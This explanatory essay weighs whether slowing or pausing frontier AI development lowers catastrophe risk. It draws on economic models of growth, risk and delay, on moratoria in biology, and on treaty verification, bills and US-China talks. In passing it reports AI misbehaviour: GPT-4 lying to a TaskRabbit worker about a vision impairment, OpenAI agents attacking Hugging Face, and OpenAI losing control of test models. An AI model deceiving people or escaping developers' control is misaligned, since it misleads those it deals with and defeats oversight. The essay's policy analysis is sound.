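Slowing development can increase the risk of catastrophe. Gan considers a rule that limits the share of computing power for capability research, so that development takes 30 months instead of 18. If safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 80 percent, because the laboratory spends longer with each dangerous model. Even a strict limit on monthly hazard raises the total risk by 20 percentage points if safety research is a quarter as productive as the forecasters' judgments imply and full speed still carries a 75 percent risk. The laboratory then has to advance so slowly that a low monthly hazard accumulates over several years.

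A pause at the beginning is an exception. It lowers the risk by nearly 5 points even if the laboratory learns nothing, because the first model isn't very dangerous and the laboratory later has enough computing power to pass quickly through the more dangerous stages. But this assumes that taking a step faster doesn't make it more dangerous. If it does, catching up after a pause could increase the risk.

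### Why faster growth could be safer

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that people who care about civilisation's long-term survival should usually want faster technological progress. In their basic model, the yearly chance of a catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. If that chance never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is certain eventually, and slower progress only postpones it. If it does fall far enough, faster progress gets people through the dangerous levels sooner. A world that stopped advancing would face today's risk every year until a catastrophe happened.

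Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect the hazard to fall. As people become richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they give up more consumption for safety. Even if each new technology is dangerous in itself, the hazard can rise at first and then fall, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". In their model, survival requires the value of extra consumption to diminish fairly quickly.

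The numerical example in *Existential Risk and Growth* starts with a hazard of about 0.1 percent a year today. The hazard peaks roughly 25 years from now, and civilisation has about a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden ten-year leap forward would avoid the next decade's hazard and raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The example therefore gives a reason not to assume that slower is safer, but the benefit of speed is small.

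The benefit also depends on dangerous and protective technologies speeding up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a technology whose dangers grow over time while protection improves on its own schedule. Suppose the hazard at time t is

(1 + t)^k × 1/(1 + t)²,

where the first part is the danger from technology and the second is the effect of protection. If k is 0.5, the total hazard over all future time is 2, and civilisation has a 14 percent chance of surviving. If technology speeds up so that k is 1.5, the total is infinite and a catastrophe is certain.

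People who want to pace AI fear something like this, since they think capability is accelerating and safety research is not keeping up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result concerns progress in general, so it doesn't show that accelerating AI capability alone would be safe. They note that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding or slowing all research. Speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones in this way is called differential development. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) sets out the argument that faster growth can mean fewer years at risk, but also suggests that several years of differential development could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near.

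Step risk changes the result too. If each experiment is equally dangerous no matter when someone performs it, performing them all sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. If experiments are more dangerous when many happen at once, faster growth increases the step risk. The safest growth rate may then be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk, according to a passage from the newer version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). The newer version's abstract adds that the safest rate "may easily be high". This is an argument against permanent stagnation, and it leaves open whether AI companies are now moving faster than the safest rate.

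The idea that wealth brings safety has also drawn criticism. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* cites a commenter on an early draft who objected that countries may spend money on dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes a similar exception for failures of coordination. Wealth also grows slowly. An economy growing at 2 percent a year becomes only 3 percent richer in 18 months, which would hardly change what people are willing to pay for safety. AI might make people rich much faster than that, but its dangers would probably arrive faster too.

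### The cost of delayed benefits

Even when a delay makes AI safer, people die during it who might otherwise have lived to benefit from AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they would live for about 1,400 more years. When x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy if

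(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below 97 percent. The threshold depends heavily on the extra years. If superintelligence raised the remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, it would be 33 percent.

Never launching is an extreme alternative, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait. Let p be the initial chance of disaster, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ the death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the rate afterwards. The waiting time that maximises life expectancy is

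t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400 a year, it gives these waiting times:

| Initial chance of disaster | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
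| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits tend to make sense when safety work progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is very fast, a long wait is unnecessary, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little unless the danger is extreme. Even the launch date that maximises life expectancy can carry a large risk. If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, that date comes after 9.4 years, when there is still a 19 percent chance that everyone will die.

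Bostrom's death rate makes short delays look more harmful than they are. A rate of 1/40 gives the right average remaining lifetime, but it implies that 2.5 percent of people die each year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of eight billion people. Today's population would die at a higher rate as it aged, so the error matters less for delays of several decades.

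In Bostrom's analysis, giving less weight to distant years generally favours waiting longer, but it can favour launching sooner if superintelligence would make life much better. People who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so giving them priority favours a shorter delay. If ordinary medicine were about to slow ageing dramatically, people would lose much less by waiting, and he suggests that a delay of 50 years might then make sense.

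In his most detailed models, Bostrom distinguishes the years before anyone can build the system from the period when it exists but is not yet in wide use. In the second period, researchers could study the real system and use its abilities to help them. Bostrom expects this to bring a "safety windfall", a burst of safety progress that would be greatest in the first weeks or months and slow after a year or so. He therefore advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then, in many cases, pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment.

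This is close to the caution argument because most of the delay comes after the capability exists. But it is good advice only if developers can hold the finished system safely. In Gan's main scenario, a one-month pause helps most at the start. After about 16 months, a pause at the usual level of safety research adds more risk than it removes, because the current model is already dangerous and few later steps remain to protect.

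Bostrom and Gan therefore disagree about timing largely because they make different assumptions about the danger of holding back an advanced model. Bostrom does consider a case in which the death rate doubles once the system exists, and finds that the best pause becomes somewhat shorter. In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of models it was testing, which suggests that developers shouldn't assume a held-back system is safe. However, the incident killed nobody, and better isolation might have prevented it.

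### How much risk the benefits could justify

The economist Charles Jones studied a related trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarises it, a planner chooses how long to run AI that speeds up economic growth but has a constant yearly chance of causing extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

For example, suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times their current yearly consumption. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, another year of AI adds 0.1 to the value of being alive but puts 1 percent of that value at risk. After T years, the gain and the expected loss are equal when

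0.1 = 0.01 × (6 + 0.1T), so T = 40 years.

Running AI for that long carries a 33 percent chance of extinction. If the benefit of another dollar falls faster, in inverse proportion to the square of consumption, the planner stops after four and a half years, with a risk of about 4 percent. People who agree about the dangers of AI and its effect on growth could therefore disagree greatly about how much risk to accept.

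Jones finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces mortality. A rich person may gain little from doubling their income but would still value another healthy decade. How much risk to accept therefore depends more on whether AI can cure diseases than on whether it can make people richer.

A risk may be worth reducing even when the benefits could justify taking it. A planner who would accept a 4 percent chance of extinction to get the benefits of AI should much prefer a 2 percent chance if a short delay would achieve it. *The Economics of p(doom)* concludes in its abstract that even an unlikely catastrophe justifies substantial investment in safety research.

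Safety research can also encourage people to take risks. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Damon Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder adds that selfish actors should gamble even more, so spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the danger. Suppose a company refuses to launch a system that has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, but would accept 10 percent. If a safety technique halved the risk, the company would launch, and the world would face a 10 percent risk instead of none.

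### Present and future lives

Bostrom's models use a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might live in the future. The choice between them changes how much a delay must reduce the risk to be worthwhile.

Suppose superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone if developers launch it today. The table shows roughly how far that chance would have to fall during a year's delay to make the delay worthwhile. The third row assumes that civilisation would otherwise flourish for a million years. The last row adds a yearly 0.1 percent chance of extinction from other causes, which a successful superintelligence would remove.

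| Whose lives count | Cost of a year's delay | Necessary fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now, with Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% of them die | 1.9 percentage points |
| People alive now, with today's actual death rate | 0.8% of them die | 0.5 points |
| Everyone who might ever live | One year in a million | 0.0001 points |
| Everyone who might ever live, with other dangers | 0.1% chance of losing the future | 0.08 points |

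Someone who counts future generations equally should accept a delay that brings only a tiny improvement in safety, provided civilisation is otherwise secure. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays could be best on this view. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument implies that other dangers weaken the case for delay considerably. But even in the last row, the improvement needed to justify delay is much smaller than in the person-affecting rows, so the impersonal view generally favours more caution about AI.

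In his online introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that he planned to include the impersonal view in his analysis but left it out to limit the length. He also warns that his models do not on their own support any particular policy. Critics still thought he had given readers the wrong impression. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the position accelerationist and, in present circumstances, "abhorrent". In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, one commenter complained that a reasonable paper would have stated its central assumptions up front. Someone pointed out in reply that the subtitle mentions existing people, and that governments usually consider an even narrower group, since they care relatively little about people in other countries.

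The reply is right about how governments usually behave, but this doesn't make the person-affecting view correct. A parent who hopes to have grandchildren already cares about people who don't yet exist. Opponents of delay can still appeal to that view without being selfish, because the people who would die during a delay are real and many of them are poor. But they can't infer from the harm of delay alone that AI should be developed as fast as possible. Even on Bostrom's assumptions, waiting is often best when the risk is high and safety work is making good progress.

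### Whether a pause in 2023 would have helped

Dario Amodei became convinced in 2026 that AI companies should slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He also thinks safety researchers could now use extra time much better than before. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that pausing or slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

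Some of the evidence supports him. No model in 2023 could have organised anything like the attack on Hugging Face, so researchers could not have studied that kind of failure directly. Bostrom's safety windfall also assumes that researchers learn more from a real system than from its predecessors.

The delay from an early pause can also shrink over time. In Gan's model, a laboratory that pauses for a year at the start and then resumes its usual effort finishes only about five months late, because its computing power has grown in the meantime. Gan doesn't apply the model to 2023, but by the same formula, a six-month pause starting in March 2023 would have delayed the AI of July 2026 by only about three weeks. The real delay might have been longer if the pause had discouraged investors from paying for new computers.

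But Amodei's comparison with bacteria understates what people could learn from weaker systems. In 2017 researchers taught simulated robots and game-playing programs by asking people which of two short clips of behaviour they preferred. Companies later used this approach to make chatbots more helpful and less harmful. In October 2023 Anthropic's researchers identified meaningful patterns inside a very small language model, and within eight months they had used a similar method on one of the company's commercial models. Weaker systems also showed some deception. In a test before GPT-4's release in March 2023, the model told a worker on the website TaskRabbit that it had a vision impairment, to get the worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Human testers had helped set up the task, and the behaviour fell far short of that seen in July 2026, but researchers could still study it.

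Extra time in 2023 would have helped legislators as well as technical researchers. Legislators were still deciding what duties to place on general-purpose models, although they had less evidence than they do now of what those models might do. Amodei now argues that pacing would give society more time for public deliberation.

Gan's analysis of timing is the best test of Amodei's claim. During a later pause, stronger models may make safety research more productive, and its lessons have less time to become outdated. But some dangerous steps have already happened by then, and the current model is more dangerous to keep running. For a year-long pause in the 18-month scenario, Gan finds that pausing immediately is still best if improving models triple the productivity of safety research and its lessons last. If half of the knowledge also becomes outdated, the best time to pause is a little after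 nine months, but this reduces the risk by 48 percentage points instead of 45. An early pause can therefore achieve most of the benefit even when waiting is better.

The difference between 2023 and 2026 could be much larger than Gan's threefold increase. Suppose a year of safety research in 2026 would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, as in Gan's scenario, but a year in 2023 would have produced only a tenth as much lasting knowledge. The earlier year would then have reduced the risk to about 71 percent. On Bostrom's person-affecting assumptions, that would have been enough to justify a year's delay, since at that level of risk a reduction of little more than half a percentage point would do so. If the initial risk was 10 percent, the earlier year would have reduced it by only 0.9 points, less than the 2.2 needed to justify the delay. Someone who counts all future generations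 would probably have approved of the delay in either case.

Amodei may well be right that slowing is more useful now than it was in 2023. That doesn't mean it made little sense then, unless people had to choose between an early pause and a later one. They may have had to. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and be less willing to pause again when it would help more.

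## Whether research can be slowed, and which research

The timing of a pause matters only if a pause is possible, and many opponents of slowing research doubt that it is. They argue that if a technology is useful, somebody will build it, and restraint only changes who builds it first.

### Late is different from never

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, from *Superintelligence*, holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Nobody can test this properly, but it is plausible over a long enough period, because a generation that gives up a capability can't bind later generations, who will have better tools for developing it.

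The conjecture contains no dates, however, so it would hold whether superintelligence arrived in 2030 or 2130. People who call slowing research futile need to argue separately that nobody can change the date by enough to matter. Bostrom does not infer this from the conjecture.

Many technologies have been delayed for long periods. Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, listed some of them in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). One is a vaccine against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. American regulators barred human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s. The list also includes nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how common restraint is, partly because a technology that nobody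 built is easy to overlook.

These lists show that delay is possible, but not that it was wise. The ban on streptococcus trials may have led to many deaths. Restraint also wasn't always the cause of the delay, since some technologies are less useful than they first appear. Grace acknowledges that this may be true of biological and chemical weapons.

### Four cases from biology

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. No law backed the request, but by Berg's later account all scientists observed it.

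The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments and still prohibited the most dangerous ones. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) imposed similar rules on the researchers it funded in 1976, and began to relax them a few years later as the danger looked smaller than scientists had feared.

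The delay did not seriously set back the technology. Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, was founded in 1976, and its scientists and their partners made human insulin in bacteria in 1978. But the competition to make insulin led some researchers to breach the rules or find ways around them. A team in San Francisco used a piece of DNA before the NIH had certified it. A Harvard team flew to a high-security laboratory in England because the American rules made work with natural human genes difficult. Genentech's partners avoided that restriction by building the gene chemically.

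The second case is research that makes viruses more dangerous, often called gain-of-function research. In 2011 news emerged that two teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to such work, but it lasted a year. In October 2014, after several accidents in government laboratories, the United States stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. The pause at first affected 21 projects, and the NIH later let about half of them resume. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such proposals. Both bird flu teams later received approval to continue. In May 2025 an executive order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials wrote a new policy.

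Nobody knows whether the 2014 pause prevented an accident. It showed that a government can stop research within days if it funds the work, but a funding pause doesn't bind private or foreign laboratories.

Restraint over heritable gene editing has lasted longer. Scientists called for a halt in March 2015, before anyone had used the new CRISPR editing method to produce a baby. In December 2015 an international summit said that clinical use would be irresponsible at that stage, and the US Congress barred regulators from considering applications for it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019, and by the end of 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed another such birth. The norm did not stop He,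 but no industry developed after his experiment. Commercial interest has since increased, and in 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study heritable editing.

The most recent case is a call not to create mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. The molecules of living things have a consistent "handedness", like a left or right glove, and those of a mirror bacterium would have the opposite handedness. Immune systems might therefore not recognise it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They thought it was at least a decade away and asked funders not to support attempts to create one. One of them, Kate Adamala, had been working towards mirror cells and stopped. Little has been lost by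 halting so far, because nobody could have finished the work by now.

### How far the cases resemble AI

| Case | Duration | Commercial value | Military value | Ease of detecting violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 7 months, then rules | Small at first | Some | Hard, but few laboratories had the skills |
| Gain-of-function funding | 3 years and 2 months | Small | Some | Easy for public grants, hard otherwise |
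| Heritable gene editing | Since 2015, with one known breach | Possibly large | Little | Hard until a child is born |
| Mirror life | Since December 2024 | Small | Doubtful, as it could also kill the attacker | Hard |
| Frontier AI | No general halt | Very large | Very large | Easy for big data centres, hard for small projects |

AI offers far more profit and military advantage than any of the biological cases did when scientists held back. Those scientists were also mostly academics who cared what their peers thought of them and depended on a few public funders. A company that has to pay for billions of dollars of computers has stronger reasons to continue. Asilomar is therefore weak evidence that AI companies would comply with a voluntary halt.

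Arms control is a closer comparison in terms of military value, and its success seems to depend a lot on how easily violations can be detected. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years after joining it. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left underground nuclear tests legal because they were difficult to detect, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Training the most capable AI models is easier to detect than biological weapons work because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, whereas a dangerous virus can be grown in an ordinary-looking room.

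### Choosing which research to slow

Governments can slow some kinds of research more than others. Bostrom has argued since 2002 for differential development, the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022), which describes several ways one technology can reduce the risk from another. It can make the risky technology safer, as better alignment methods would for AI. It can protect people without changing the risky technology, as a spam filter does against AI-written fraud. Or it can replace the risky technology, as solar panels replace coal. Funders can ask whether a protective technology is likely to arrive before the danger it addresses, and pay to speed up its development if it isn't.

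In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, recommends relying mainly on speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as vaccines, air filtration and secure software, without giving anyone central control. But in 2025 he suggested developing the means to cut the computing power available worldwide by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment, because he thought defences might not be ready in time.

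The main objection, which von Neumann raised in 1955, is that the same work is often both protective and dangerous. Training models on human preferences began partly as safety research, but it also helped turn language models into products that attracted enormous investment. A model that finds software flaws can help a hospital repair them or a criminal exploit them. Gain-of-function researchers likewise said their experiments would help doctors prepare for a pandemic.

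This overlap makes differential development less precise, but people can still distinguish projects by their likely balance of effects. Securing a model's weights protects the public and does almost nothing to make the next model more capable, while a much larger training run does the reverse. The scientists who warned about mirror life drew a fairly clear line within a single field. They would let chemists keep making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs, and would stop only the effort to create a living mirror organism. The hardest case in AI is alignment research that also makes products more useful. Companies already have a commercial reason to pay for that work, so public money may do more good in security and monitoring.

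### Rivals, relocation and unused computing power

Politicians' most common objection is that a country that slows down will lose to one that doesn't. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, accept part of this objection. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

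Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, extends the model of a single laboratory to two countries. A halted leader stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests, because a follower makes much of its progress by copying. Suppose the gap in capability is G, the follower's own research closes an amount a each month, and copying closes a fraction δ of whatever gap remains. At constant speeds, the follower draws level after

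T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

If copying at first contributes four times as much as the follower's own research, a six-month lead lasts about a year. As the follower approaches the leader, it runs out of things to copy and has to do the remaining research itself.

A leader could use that year for safety research. In the model, the chance that either country causes a catastrophe falls from 80 percent if both race to 29 percent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months. But this assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. If both countries finish, the pause reduces the risk only from 99 to 94 percent, because the follower's system remains almost as dangerous.

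Some domestic rules could even backfire. Gan considers a limit on monthly risk and a rule that makes researchers use an older model to develop the next one. The first reduces the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, and the second reduces it to 68 percent. But when a rival is racing, the first raises the worldwide risk from 80 to 97 percent, and the second raises it to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader most at the end, when the models are most dangerous, so the follower, which does less safety research, can catch up. Spreading the delay over the whole period works much better. If the leader devotes 5 percent of its computing power to capability research and 25 percent to safety throughout, the worldwide risk is 41 percent.

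Grace questions whether "race" is the right word. In an ordinary arms race, the winner gains security. If the first superintelligence would probably kill everyone, including its builders, a country gains nothing by building it first. A leader who thinks the risk is 1 percent will still see an advantage in being first, so the strength of the objection that a rival would get ahead depends partly on how dangerous people believe AI to be.

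Research can also move to a country with weaker rules, as the Harvard insulin team did. AI researchers can move more easily than biologists in one respect, because they can operate computers on another continent, but they still need access to the computers. Scher and colleagues point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. A country hosting a relocated laboratory would need access to that supply chain or to China's, which is smaller but growing. Strict rules in one country could drive some work abroad, though probably not all of it.

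The third objection is that a pause leaves a "hardware overhang". Companies would continue to accumulate chips while they couldn't use them to train stronger models, and capability would jump once the pause ended. With computing power growing as fast as Gan assumes, the speed of research at a given level of capability doubles every year. After a two-year pause, research would restart four times as fast. Development that would have taken 18 months would then take T months, where

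2^(T/12) − 1 = (2^(18/12) − 1)/4, so T = 6.5.

The pause would delay the final system by only about a year, and society would have six and a half months instead of 18 to react to the changes along the way.

This objection is a good reason not to end a pause all at once. Regulators could limit how much of the accumulated computing power developers may use for capability research, as Gan's proposal to repeat the original schedule would do. They could also limit the supply of new chips or data centres. A pause would probably also discourage some investment in chips, an effect the model doesn't include. The objection is hardest to answer if the pause expires with no rules to replace it.

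### Verifying a pause

Several AI leaders say they would slow down if others did. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were also pausing, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Such offers achieve little unless each side can find out what the others are doing.

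Gan models this as a game between two countries that have agreed to pause. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances secretly while the other waits gets 3.2, and the country that waits gets 0.6. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing no matter what the other does, so both race.

Now suppose inspectors discover secret work at an average rate of m findings a month, and the victim has w months to respond before it loses its position. If they discover the work in time, the victim restarts its own programme, and both countries get the racing payoff. Cheating doesn't pay if

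1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5,

which requires mw to be at least 0.383. That is only a 32 percent chance of catching the cheat in time. Such a low chance is enough because successful cheating gains a country just 0.7, whereas discovery costs it 1.5.

But monitoring costs each country 27m in the example, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m can't exceed 0.056. The victim therefore needs at least 6.9 months to respond. At the start of the pause, the leader has 12 months before the follower could overtake it. As computing power grows, a secret programme could catch up faster, so the time left falls to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 after two years. It reaches 6.9 months after 18.9 months, when the agreement stops being worthwhile even though neither side has cheated.

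| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The victim needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower verifiably does as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

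The exact dates mean little, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration. The model also leaves out the risk that inspectors will steal secrets, which may be one of the main reasons arms control is rare. But it shows a real problem for long pauses, because the time to respond shrinks as computing power grows. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, for example, would have the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040, longer than the agreement lasts in any row of the table. To last that long, an agreement probably needs to limit chips as well as training.

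The threat to restart if the other country cheats must also be believable. If a race carried an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the country that was cheated would rather lose its lead than join the race, and the cheater would know this. In this version of the example, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. By month 6.1, safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to be believable. Extreme danger gives both countries more reason to want an agreement, but it makes the threat a less reliable way to enforce one.

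### A treaty that would restrict research

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, have drafted a treaty. The United States and China would lead it, and it could last for decades. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models.

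To enforce these limits, countries would find and register existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with chips that together exceed the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power use and rerun declared computations to check what the chips were doing. The treaty's governing council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, which would slow the clock in Gan's model.

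The draft goes further than most proposals because it would also ban some research into algorithms and chip design. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think limits on training would fail without it. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations. After five more years of progress at that rate, the same chips could match the result in

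730 days ÷ 3^5 = 3 days.

Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually for home computers. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary computation by an estimated factor of seven. Another approach to AI might need far fewer chips from the start.

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal. For other research, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. They cite as precedents the restrictions on nuclear research since 1946 and an international centre that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work.

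Counting researchers may be a less effective method now than it was in 2025, because AI agents already do a growing share of the work at companies such as OpenAI. A small secret team could therefore achieve more than its size suggests. Those agents need chips, so finding the chips matters even more. Scher and colleagues say that clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to detect. They also acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could escape notice.

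Scher and colleagues argue that waiting would make dangerous models harder to control. Once someone has trained one, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, and chips spread to more places every year. This is a reasonable argument for preparing inspections early, but it is less persuasive for an immediate ban, because it depends on how close the dangerous models are and a ban would have major drawbacks. Scher and colleagues list many of these themselves, including lost benefits, the end of America's lead, leaked secrets and powers that governments could abuse. They also concede that the political will doesn't exist yet.

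### The proposed American ban

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a U.S. bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans before starting work and get approval before deployment. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Employees of several leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

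The bill's definitions are broad. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. According to Roll Call, the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, which include the ability to deceive people. GPT-4 deceived a person in a 2023 test. Read literally, the ban might cover models that millions of people already use, so the new department would have to decide which to exempt.

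The bill would require the government to seek international agreements, but the domestic pause would not wait for them, so the objection about rivals applies in full. If Gan's estimate is roughly right, the United States would have about a year before it lost its lead, and creating a federal department and writing its first rules could easily take longer. Casar replies that no other industry sets its own safety limits according to how much risk it is willing to take. That is a good argument for binding rules, but it doesn't show that one country should stop before the others agree.

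### The antitrust suit

Companies that try to slow down together risk antitrust lawsuits. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that four people who pay for AI chatbots sued the four companies in a federal court in California on September 18, 2026. The plaintiffs allege that the companies broke antitrust law when their leaders publicly supported Dario Amodei's proposal for a slowdown six days earlier. They argue that slower progress would give subscribers less for their money.

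The plaintiffs complain that rivals substituted "collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. But a company that slows alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, which is why Amodei asked for coordination. He had foreseen the legal problem and requested a narrow waiver for certain safety discussions. Sam Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption.

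Hawley has a point, because companies could use a safety agreement to protect their profits from new competitors. A government could reduce that danger by setting the pace itself, or by approving each agreement and publishing its terms. The suit also shows that slowing AI is difficult partly because of laws that legislators could change.

### Talks between the United States and China

The US and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to begin new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that they had held the first round by late September, even though Trump was publicly rejecting limits on AI. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create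 a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, and China said in its account that people should always control AI (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). None of these announcements limits research or allows inspectors into data centres.

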